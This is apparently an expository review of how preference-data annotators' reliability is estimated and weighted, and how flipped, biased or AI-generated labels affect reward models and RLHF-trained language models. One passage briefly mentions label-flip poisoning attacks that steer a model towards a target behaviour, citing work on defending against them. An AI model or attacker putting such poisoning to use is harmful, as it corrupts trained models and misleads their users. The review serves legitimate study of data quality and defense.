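Developers have used rules and technical barriers to keep annotators from relying on AI. HelpSteer3's annotators could search the internet but not use language models, and had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI, blocked known browser-based agents and flagged participants who selected and copied text. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can fully rule out AI use.

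Software that detects AI-written text is little help when the worker only clicks on an answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead look for agreement between workers that copying a chatbot would not explain. The developer has a language model label the same items, then compares workers' answers on only the items that the model gave the same label, such as A. Two workers who both copied the model will have chosen A every time, so their agreement is not evidence that they read the items. Two workers who did read them will tend to depart from the model's label on the same ones.

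The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets without an answer key. However, it needs several workers to label the same items, and it should work less well as chatbots improve. If a chatbot is almost always right, careful workers will nearly always agree with it, making them hard to distinguish from workers who copied its answers.

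## Estimating each annotator's reliability from the labels and weighting by it

Screening requires test items, expert checks or repeated questions. A developer who has only the finished labels can still estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they agree with the others, and then give the more accurate ones more weight. Comparing weighted with unweighted results also gives indirect evidence about whether the data's quality depends on a few annotators. If those few supply most of the information, giving them more weight should noticeably improve the result.

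### Accuracy without an answer key

Agreement rates can show which annotators are more accurate, but only if there are at least three annotators. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 72.5 percent of comparisons, Ana and Cal on 59 percent, and Ben and Cal on 55 percent. If their errors are independent, doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting one gives (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The results for the three pairs are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.10. Multiplying the two results that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.45 × 0.18 / 0.10 = 0.81. This equals (2p − 1)², where p is Ana's accuracy, so p is 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.75 for Ben and 0.60 for Cal.

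The number 0.81 also has a negative square root, −0.9. With that root, Ana would be right 5 percent of the time, Ben 25 percent and Cal 40 percent, and the agreement rates would be the same. Every method of this kind therefore needs an outside assumption, usually that most annotators do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a general procedure. They had medical records in mind, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their procedure alternates between guessing the answers and scoring the observers. A simplified version works as follows for five annotators who judge the same six comparisons:

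| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

1. Guess the answers. The majority vote is a common starting point.
2. Score the annotators against these guesses. Ana and Ben match five of the six (83 percent), while Cal, Dee and Eli match four each (67 percent).
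3. Guess again, weighting each vote by log(p/(1 − p)). The weights are 1.61 for Ana and Ben and 0.69 for the others. In comparison 6, the two votes for B now total 3.22 and the three votes for A total 2.08, so B becomes the better guess, with a probability of 76 percent.
4. Score the annotators again, counting each label by the probability that it is right. Ana and Ben rise to 93 percent, Cal and Dee fall to 55 percent, and Eli falls to 53 percent. The probability of B in comparison 6 rises to 99 percent.

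With further rounds, the estimated accuracy of Ana and Ben approaches 100 percent and that of the other three approaches 50 percent, the accuracy of a spammer. Ana and Ben overrule the other three because the two always agree with each other, while the others do not.

Six comparisons are far too few to justify this certainty. If all five people had flipped coins, there would be a 15 percent chance that at least two of them agreed on all six, and the procedure could then have mistaken those two for experts.

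Dawid and Skene's full version gives each annotator a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. If annotators may declare a tie, for example, the table can reflect one annotator's habit of calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. Dawid and Skene describe the underlying method, expectation-maximization (EM), as "slow but sure".

With a large panel, labels can be combined almost as accurately without knowing each annotator's accuracy in advance. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, prove that several EM methods reduce errors at the fastest possible rate as the panel grows, provided they start from good enough estimates. In a choice between two answers, an annotator with accuracy p adds −log(2√(p(1 − p))) to this rate. This is 0.83 at p = 0.95, 0.14 at 0.75 and 0.02 at 0.60, so one annotator at 0.95 adds as much as about six at 0.75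 or 41 at 0.60. If a minority of annotators are reliable and the rest are close to guessing, a developer with enough overlapping labels can identify the reliable ones and give their labels more weight.

### What weighting adds to a majority vote

MACE, a popular variant, was designed for crowdworkers who click carelessly to earn more. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) assume that an annotator either gives the right label or spams, choosing by personal habit regardless of the item. Someone who always picks the first option therefore gets a low trust score, even though they are right about half the time. In the study by Zhang, Mille and colleagues, filtering with MACE raised agreement among the unscreened summary raters. This shows that MACE can find people who agree with each other, but not that they are right.

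Simulations can test accuracy directly. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) simulated six annotators with error rates between 5 and 30 percent, who compared wines of known quality. Its EM method estimated error rates between 3 and 27 percent and ranked the six annotators in the right order. It also recovered the right answer in 97.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 95.9 percent for a majority vote, though the method also uses the wines' measured properties, which may account for part of the gain. The advantage shrank when all six annotators were noisier and disappeared when there were only three.

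Weighting helped even less when the errors weren't artificial. Gupta and Narayanan had five simple computer programs, each right between 60 and 72 percent of the time, judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. A majority vote was right on 78.0 percent of pairs and the weighted method on 78.1 percent. Letting each program's reliability vary with the type of comparison raised the weighted method's accuracy to 79.7 percent. A single weight per annotator can therefore miss useful differences, since someone may be reliable on one kind of question and poor on another.

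### Models for pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's procedure needs several people to judge the same comparison, but pairwise models can work when different comparisons share items. For example, if other annotators have ranked X above Z and Z above Y, someone who prefers Y to X is probably wrong, even if nobody else compared X and Y directly.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adds a reliability β_s for each annotator s to the Bradley-Terry formula:

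P(A over B) = β_s σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − β_s) σ(r_B − r_A)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so σ(r_A − r_B) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. An annotator with β_s = 1 follows the true scores, one with β_s = 0 follows the reverse, and one with β_s = ½ is a spammer.

Shejole and colleagues instead put the reliability inside the formula:

P(A over B) = σ(β_s (r_A − r_B))

In this version β_s is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for a spammer and −1 for an adversary, who tends to pick the worse item.

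The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliability. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with β_s = 0.8 is right at most 80 percent of the time, however obvious the choice, much like someone who clicks without reading on some items. In the second formula, an annotator is more like a reader who misses fine distinctions but notices large ones. With β_s = 0.5, the annotator picks the better of two items 62 percent of the time when their scores differ by one point and 88 percent when they differ by four.

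Shejole and colleagues' method, BoRaEM, first gives every annotator a reliability, β, of 0.8. It then alternates between estimating the items' scores from the reliabilities and the reliabilities from the scores. Choosing an item that scores far below the other lowers an annotator's β more than choosing one that scores slightly below. The researchers prove that each round gets close to its best solution, but only for scores between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an ideal annotator would pick the better item at most 55 percent of the time, so the case for using BoRaEM on clearer comparisons rests on experiments.

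### Small gains on cleaned data

Shejole and colleagues published their experiments on two datasets with real crowdworkers and known answers in August 2026. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the answer key was the people's actual ages. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions about pairs with a large age gap to remove spammers. In the other dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read.

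| Method | FaceAge: pairs in the right order | Reading passages: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry, equal weights | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, the best weighted method corrected only about one pair in 500. If a small minority of annotators had supplied most of the information in the cleaned data, weighting should have helped more. FaceAge looks more like the theoretical pool in which most annotators had an accuracy of 0.75 than the one in which most had an accuracy of 0.60. Ideal weighting saved few labels in the 0.75 pool.

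However, two features of FaceAge would keep the gain small even if some workers were much better than others. Each photo appears in about 55 comparisons, enough for many independent errors to cancel out without weighting. Some people also look older or younger than they are, which misleads careful and careless workers alike. The result is good evidence that giving the best workers extra weight isn't necessary for the final ranking, but weaker evidence that workers are equally accurate.

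The two-point gain on reading passages suggests that differences between workers mattered more there. The study doesn't report whether anyone had removed spammers from that dataset, so it's unclear whether the gain came from a few excellent workers or from discounting some very bad ones.

The researchers then added artificial spammers to FaceAge, each making about as many comparisons as a real worker. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the spammers' share of the pool rose from zero to 44.4 percent, plain Bradley-Terry lost substantial accuracy, while BoRaEM and similar methods lost much less.

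Random spammers mostly add noise, because their votes favour neither item on average. Adversaries do more damage. When they make up 44.4 percent of the pool, there are eight of them for every ten real workers, and if they reverse the answers that real workers would give, they cancel about four-fifths of the real workers' signal. Identifying the real workers then matters a great deal. But real workers are still 55.6 percent of the pool, so the experiment shows the value of separating an honest majority from a large group of bad annotators, and doesn't show that a few annotators carry the rest.

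### Training language models on the estimates

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, from July 2026, used labels from real people to test whether reliability estimates improve a trained language model. The MultiPref dataset, with 10,461 comparisons, identifies its 227 annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each of the six label positions in a record as one person. Each HelpSteer2 reliability score may therefore combine the work of many people.

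The researchers first applied a version of Dawid and Skene's procedure with three possible labels: A, B or a tie. They dropped every comparison that the procedure classed as a tie and trained on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. With their scaling, a unanimous comparison never counted more than twice as much as an evenly split one.

They trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three training methods on each dataset. Two benchmarks measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. Of the 36 results, 32 improved and four got slightly worse, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. For models trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, Llama's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, while Qwen's fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

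The largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered the model's score. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with one method reduced its Arena-Hard score from 36.9 percent to 6.1 percent. When the same method used the reliability estimates, the score after training was 26.1 percent, still lower than before training.

These models improved, but giving more weight to reliable annotators may not be the main reason. The procedure raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 percent, so it also removed many disputed comparisons. A simpler filter, which dropped the comparisons annotators felt least sure about, raised Llama's Arena-Hard score to 45.2 percent, about half of the full gain. The method also helped on HelpSteer2, where labels weren't linked to individual annotators, which would be surprising if the benefit depended on recognising careful individuals. The researchers argue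 instead that the six positions capture real differences in annotation behaviour. Dropping the same number of comparisons based on disagreement alone would help separate the two explanations.

### Users who share no comparisons

Ordinary chatbot users write their own prompts, so two users rarely judge the same answers. Cai and Li propose estimating each user's attentiveness by offering one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while a user who clicks at random chooses it half the time.

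Cai and Li tested this on simulated users. In most experiments, 400 users labelled 50 comparisons each. When a user was attentive, a reward model made the choices, and otherwise a coin flip did. They then trained a language model on the labels of the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive.

Filtering improved the trained model in all four main tests. When a fifth of users were careless most of the time, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 63 to 67 percent on one set of prompts and from 67 to 73 percent on another. When attentiveness varied continuously, filtering raised the win rates from 58 to 64 percent and from 67 to 68 percent.

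The method requires one model to be clearly stronger than the other. The next table shows how many times out of 50 comparisons, on average, each of two users would choose the stronger model if one user is attentive 98 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The last three columns contain the win rates that Cai and Li measured.

| Stronger model's win rate with attentive users | Attentive user's choices | Careless user's choices | No filter | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness known |
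|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 | 30 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 37 | 27 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In the last row, both answers came from the same model, so users' attentiveness couldn't be estimated from their choices, and filtering didn't help. But a developer who knew each user's true attentiveness could still have gained eight points. Annotators may therefore differ in reliability even when weighting them by estimated reliability doesn't help.

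Keeping 80 percent of users worked best when most were attentive, and a stricter filter was better when users were attentive only half the time on average. But in every simulated crowd, filtering out more users eventually hurt because the loss of data outweighed the benefit of removing careless users. This counts against relying on only the very best few, at least with 50 labels per person. Real users may behave differently from the simulated ones, since their attention probably varies with the length and subject of the answers.

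### Monitoring and paying annotators

An employer can also use reliability estimates to change how annotators work. Liu and colleagues studied how to monitor annotators and pay them for careful work. Their results come from theory and from calculations on existing preference datasets, and they did not hire annotators or train a language model.

Liu and colleagues first calculated how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four datasets, it took about 100 to 500 checks to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level, even under very favourable assumptions. The fourth dataset, in which most comparisons had a clear winner, needed far fewer. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly review could mean checking several hundred, so the employer might as well have the experts do the labelling. This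 is why they prefer to repeat items and check each annotator's self-consistency.

They then compared a bonus scheme, in which annotators receive a fixed sum if they pass a threshold, with a linear scheme, in which pay rises with the share of checked labels that pass. Both fall short of an ideal scheme in which the employer can see how careful each person is, because careful annotators sometimes fail a check by bad luck and want compensation for that risk. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay and to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under linear pay, but only to about 44 percent under the bonus.

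In this model, annotators choose how careful to be. If real annotators do too, the number of careful people in a workforce isn't fixed, and better pay could make the data less dependent on a few careful people. But paying for self-consistency would also reward annotators who follow fixed habits, so an employer would need other checks.

### When estimation fails

The estimates are unstable when annotators have labelled few comparisons. Even with a perfect answer key, the measured accuracy of someone who is right 75 percent of the time has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after ten comparisons and 6 points after 50. The error is larger without an answer key. In the calculation for Ana, Ben and Cal, if the developer had measured the agreement between Ben and Cal as 53 percent instead of 55, Ana's estimated accuracy would have been an impossible 108 percent. An error of two points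 is ordinary even when two people have labelled the same 600 comparisons.

In a simulation by Shejole and colleagues of 500 workers with no adversaries, plain Bradley-Terry, which weights all workers equally, beat the weighted methods when there were only a few comparisons per worker. The weighted methods had to estimate 500 extra numbers from the same data, and the errors in those estimates outweighed the benefit of weighting.

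Developers can make the estimates more stable by pulling uncertain ones towards a default value, but the choice of default affects the weights. BoRaEM pulls each annotator's estimated reliability towards zero, the value for a spammer, and does so most strongly for people with few labels. A careful person who labels three comparisons may therefore get less weight per label than an equally careful person who labels 300. This could make a dataset appear to depend on its most prolific annotators only because the method had more evidence about them.

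Too little overlap is a more basic problem. Scores for two items are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. On a leaderboard, millions of votes compare a few hundred models, so such chains are plentiful. In preference data for training, each prompt usually has its own answers, and comparisons from different prompts have no item in common. If each comparison also has only one label, Dawid and Skene's procedure and Crowd-BT have nothing to check an annotator against. The developer must then collect repeated labels, use a model that predicts scores from the text, or know something about the answers in advance, as Cai and Li do when one answer comes from a stronger model.

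Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose Cal, Dee and Eli always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in three of the six comparisons. They would agree with one another every time and win every majority vote. If Ana and Ben always picked the right answer, they would match the majority in only three comparisons. The procedure would rate Cal, Dee and Eli as perfect and Ana and Ben as spammers, and further rounds would not correct this.

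FactorBT, another method Shejole and colleagues compared, addresses part of this problem. It assumes that each annotator sometimes judges the items and sometimes follows an irrelevant feature, such as which side of the screen an item is on. The developer has to know which features are irrelevant and record them. Screen position is easy to treat as irrelevant because it is unrelated to quality. Length is harder because a longer answer is sometimes better, and the labels alone can't show whether annotators who prefer longer answers have read them.

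## Training experiments with corrupted, removed or corrected labels

Estimating annotators' reliability is worth the effort only if bad labels make the trained model worse. To test this, researchers reverse a known share of the choices in a preference dataset and train a model on the result. These experiments help show whether data quality depends on a few careful annotators, because removing those annotators raises the share of wrong labels. But almost all of the experiments corrupt labels without regard to who supplied them, so they show how much a model depends on correct labels and only indirectly how much it depends on particular people.

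### Random flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets after flipping 30 percent of the labels at random. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept:

| Base model | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
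| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but these percentages of best accuracy understate the losses, because guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70 percent, a model that only guessed would still keep 71 percent of it. On that assumption, the model that kept 78.9 percent would have lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, and a model that kept 95 percent would have lost less than a fifth.

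Random flips do limited damage because they usually leave the better answer ahead. If annotators would choose an answer 90 percent of the time, flipping 30 percent of their labels at random still leaves 66 percent in its favor. The reward model can still learn which answer is better, but with a smaller gap between the scores. Shen and colleagues saw this effect as they flipped more labels, with the predicted probabilities clustering around 50 percent.

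Spammers are right half the time, so flipping 30 percent of labels is equivalent to having 60 percent come from spammers and the rest from perfect annotators. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested arbitrary labels directly. The reward model scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench with no arbitrary labels, 80.4 percent when a quarter were arbitrary, and 75.7 percent when half were. At half, it kept three-quarters of its original advantage over guessing.

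The results above concern reward models, but Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the finished language model. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations. They treated a larger reward model's choices as correct and corrupted them at different rates. They then counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before this training.

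When fewer than 30 percent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 percent of labels were wrong but did harm at 50 percent. It made little difference whether the errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on close comparisons.

This curve gives a rough idea of how much a model could depend on a careful minority. In the imagined pool of 100 annotators, ten have an accuracy of 0.95. If the other 90 have an accuracy of 0.75, removing the ten raises the share of wrong labels from 23 to 25 percent, which should lower the win rate by less than two points. If the other 90 have an accuracy of 0.60, the share rises from 36.5 to 40 percent. The curve is steeper there, so the win rate could fall by about three to ten points.

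### Training methods that allow for errors

Developers can also compensate for random flips without finding out who made them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss function of direct preference optimization. If L is the ordinary loss and ε the share of labels flipped, their version is

[(1 − ε) × L(label as given) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. The researchers tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with the labels flipped in 40 percent of them. Ordinary training reached an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean data. The corrected loss restored the score to 0.99.

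The proven limit on the correction's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of flipped labels, so with 40 percent of labels flipped, the same guarantee takes 25 times as many comparisons. The developer has to know ε, but not which annotators are careful. Nobody knows ε for Anthropic's real labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best. With this value, Llama 2 7B improved on its starting win rate by 51.2 percent, compared with 45.8 percent under ordinary training.

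### Errors that cluster or point the same way

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the chance of a flip depend on features of the two answers, such as their length. They then reversed every label above a certain threshold, so the training data were consistently wrong about some kinds of comparison. The next table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback ranked clean test comparisons correctly:

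| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Correction for random flips | Correction that learns which pairs were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 30 percent of labels flipped, ordinary training kept only about 30 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. At 40 percent, Chowdhury and colleagues' method did worse than no correction. Larger models showed the same pattern. With 40 percent flipped, ordinary training reached 65.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 62.1 percent for Mistral 7B, and the correction for random flips changed these figures by only about one percentage point.

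The last column is probably too optimistic. The researchers flipped labels using the same kind of formula that their method then fitted, and real annotators' mistakes may not follow such a formula. Accuracy was also higher with 40 percent of labels wrong than with 10 percent, which is suspicious.

A small drop in accuracy can also accompany a large drop in the final model's performance. On a second dataset, whose preferred and rejected answers differ more clearly, flipping 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 93.5 percent, but the trained model's win rate against its starting version fell from 87 to 34 percent.

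Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped labels in a way that did not consistently favour longer answers or any other feature. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, studied errors that consistently favour a particular feature. They signed model answers with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. An annotator with the average bias would choose the answer with the favoured name about 73 percent of the time when two answers were equally good. A language model that used favoured and other names equally often before training used the favoured kind 96 percent of the time afterwards.

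Training can amplify a bias in this way because it rewards the model for choosing the favoured feature every time. In theory, a shared bias of size c multiplies the model's odds of using the feature by exp(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With c = 1 and β = 0.5, a feature the model used half the time before training would appear 88 percent of the time afterwards. This supports Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's prediction that reward models would learn errors that lean in a consistent direction while tolerating many random ones.

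The same happens with length in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57 percent of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. RLHF greatly amplifies this slight skew. Correcting for it has side effects, because some questions deserve a long answer. Two such corrections lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

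Ferrara and colleagues estimate a separate bias for each annotator and subtract it during training. On the real labels in MultiPref, this removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training caused. However, they prove that the votes reveal only the differences between annotators' biases. The votes would be the same whether longer answers were truly better or all annotators overrated them equally.

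Some consistent errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also applied a one-step shift to annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer. RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, about the same as without the shift. An annotator who overstates or understates their preferences therefore does much less harm than one who often prefers the wrong answer.

The share of wrong labels doesn't fully measure the quality of preference data, because an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage with fewer flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work in which flipping a small, well-chosen set of labels steered a model towards a target behaviour, and proposes training methods to resist such attacks.

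### Finding the labels that do harm

If mistakes cluster in certain comparisons, a developer may be able to find and correct them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked comparisons by how strongly the combined scores of several reward models supported the human label, then divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The reward models trained on the two groups with the least support did worse than guessing. Most of the other groups were useful, although the best-supported group did not give the best result on its own.

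Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for harmful labels by estimating how much each training label raised or lowered a reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons. In 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers. Given one flipped label and one unflipped label, the method scored the flipped one as more harmful 80 percent of the time. It worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons.

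They then applied the method to Anthropic's original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The trusted comparisons in this test all favoured short, helpful answers, so the method served mainly to find bias towards length. Whoever selects a set of trusted comparisons decides what counts as an error, and so has much more influence per label than an ordinary annotator.

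In a simulation from the same study, an expert labelled 432 comparisons and a non-expert labelled 8,218. Min and colleagues used the expert's labels to adjust how the non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The non-expert's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 percent, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 percent.

### RLTHF: correcting a small share of AI labels

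Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, go further and have people label only the comparisons that an AI probably got wrong. RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, using a prompt that describes the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same comparisons. If it gives the AI's preferred answer a much higher score, the AI's label is usually right. If the gap is small or reversed, the label is suspect.
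3. The software reverses the most suspect labels automatically, and people judge the next most suspect ones.
4. A new reward model trains on the human judgments, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that seem safest. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
5. The final reward model relabels the whole dataset, and a language model trains on the result.

On Anthropic's dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent with human labels for 6 percent of comparisons. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with 7 percent. The next table compares language models with 3 billion parameters trained on different labels. It shows how often another AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred their answers to those of the same model before preference training:

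| Source of the labels | Anthropic | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a random 6 or 7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels for everything, after alteration | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for everything | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat the fully "human" labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 4,000 test prompts, those leads are only about twice the standard error, so it is safer to say that RLTHF did at least as well. Targeting clearly mattered on Anthropic's data, where labeling a random 6 percent helped much less.

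This experiment used no new human judgments. When the method called for a human label, the researchers took it from the existing dataset, whose labels they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that did not match the model's prediction, which was 25 percent of the Anthropic labels and 20 percent of the Reddit labels. The table suggests that these reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

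The figure of 6 to 7 percent therefore correctly counts the labels looked up, but it doesn't measure how much human work was saved. Producing the altered labels required human judgments on the entire dataset. The altered labels also matched what a reward model had already learned, so another reward model could probably learn them more easily than the judgments of real people. In practice, annotators would get the hardest comparisons, which take longer and lead to more mistakes.

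The human labels were still essential. In a version that started with the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on Anthropic's data reached 87.7 percent after five rounds, but it stayed at about 75 percent without any human labels.

RLTHF shows that human labels on a minority of items can be enough, but not that a minority of annotators can be. Six percent of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons is about 9,700. That work could be split among ten people or 970, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. The method counts each human label four times, so a careless annotator would do more damage per label than in ordinary training. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test how annotators' mistakes affect the method.

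### Whom AI labels depend on

When a single AI model labels a whole dataset, it is the only annotator, so any consistent error it makes affects all the labels. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came later, while human annotators had no clear preference for position. Both tended to favour moderately longer answers. Replacing the human annotators with GPT-4o would therefore add a position bias and leave the length bias in place.

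The people who write the AI's instructions also gain influence. RLTHF's prompt for summaries lists six qualities, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post, and gives more weight to those near the top. Changing the order could affect any of the 93,000 labels. A few people also write the guidelines for human labelling, but annotators may interpret them differently or point out where they make no sense.

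*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for using an AI judge. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 scored the answers using the researchers' rubrics. For instance, an assistant lost seven of ten points if it gave a student the final answer instead of helping them find it.

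The researchers also had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 of the answers, with about five ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3, the AI judge, and the average human score, but only 0.320 between an individual and the average of the other people. On this measure, o3 agreed with the group more than a typical crowdworker did.

This is evidence of agreement and doesn't show that o3 was more accurate than the most careful crowdworkers. Individual ratings include random lapses that largely cancel out in an average. A few careful people might have agreed with the average as closely as o3 did, but the published comparison covers only the typical person. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against treating the crowd's ratings as the truth.

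The researchers tended to side with o3 when they examined cases where it disagreed with the crowdworkers. This is weak support for its accuracy, because o3 was applying the researchers' own rubrics. Rewording a rubric's introduction or reordering its deductions barely changed the scores, but these tests didn't change the criteria. Other AI judges gave similar scores, with an alpha of 0.72 to 0.80 between pairs of models. If the researchers had misjudged what supports a person's control over their life, all the judges would probably have repeated the mistake. Using AI labels can therefore make the data depend less on careful crowdworkers and more on whoever writes the rubric.

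### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have removed the most accurate annotators' labels from a real preference dataset and retrained the model. Doing so would directly test whether the dataset's quality depends on those annotators.

*RE-PO* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It estimates the reliability of each MultiPref annotator during training and gives less weight to labels from those who seem unreliable. This raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 36.7 to 41.1 percent, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8 to 31.8 percent. Most annotators received high reliability estimates, and a smaller group received low ones. It therefore seems more likely that a minority of annotators lowered the data's quality than that a minority accounted for most of it. But an annotator with unusual taste could also receive a low estimate, and nobody retrained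 the models without the labels of the highest-rated annotators.

Even the best annotators' labels may depend heavily on their working conditions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what each task required, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models as well. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so only the last gain is clearly larger than the others. An experiment that removed the best annotators would therefore need to check whether better tools explained their advantage.

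## What can go wrong when a few annotators are given more weight

Giving some annotators more weight makes a dataset depend more on them, which improves the labels if they are more accurate. But for most comparisons, accuracy is measured only as agreement with the majority or an expert, and a careful annotator can disagree with both. The evidence on this risk is therefore mainly about accuracy and how developers measure it. Much of it comes from ratings of toxic or impolite text, where researchers have studied disagreement for longer than in preference data.

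### Careful people with a minority view

Suppose half of all comparisons are contested. On those, 80 percent of annotators favour brief answers and 20 percent favour detailed ones. On the other half, everyone favours the same answer. All annotators are equally careful and choose the answer they favour 90 percent of the time.

If a developer treats the majority's answer as the truth, members of the minority will appear to be right on 90 percent of the shared comparisons and 10 percent of the contested ones. When half of the comparisons are contested, their estimated accuracy is 0.5 and their log-odds weight is zero, the same as a spammer's. Members of the majority get an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20. If more than half of the comparisons were contested, the minority's weight would be negative.

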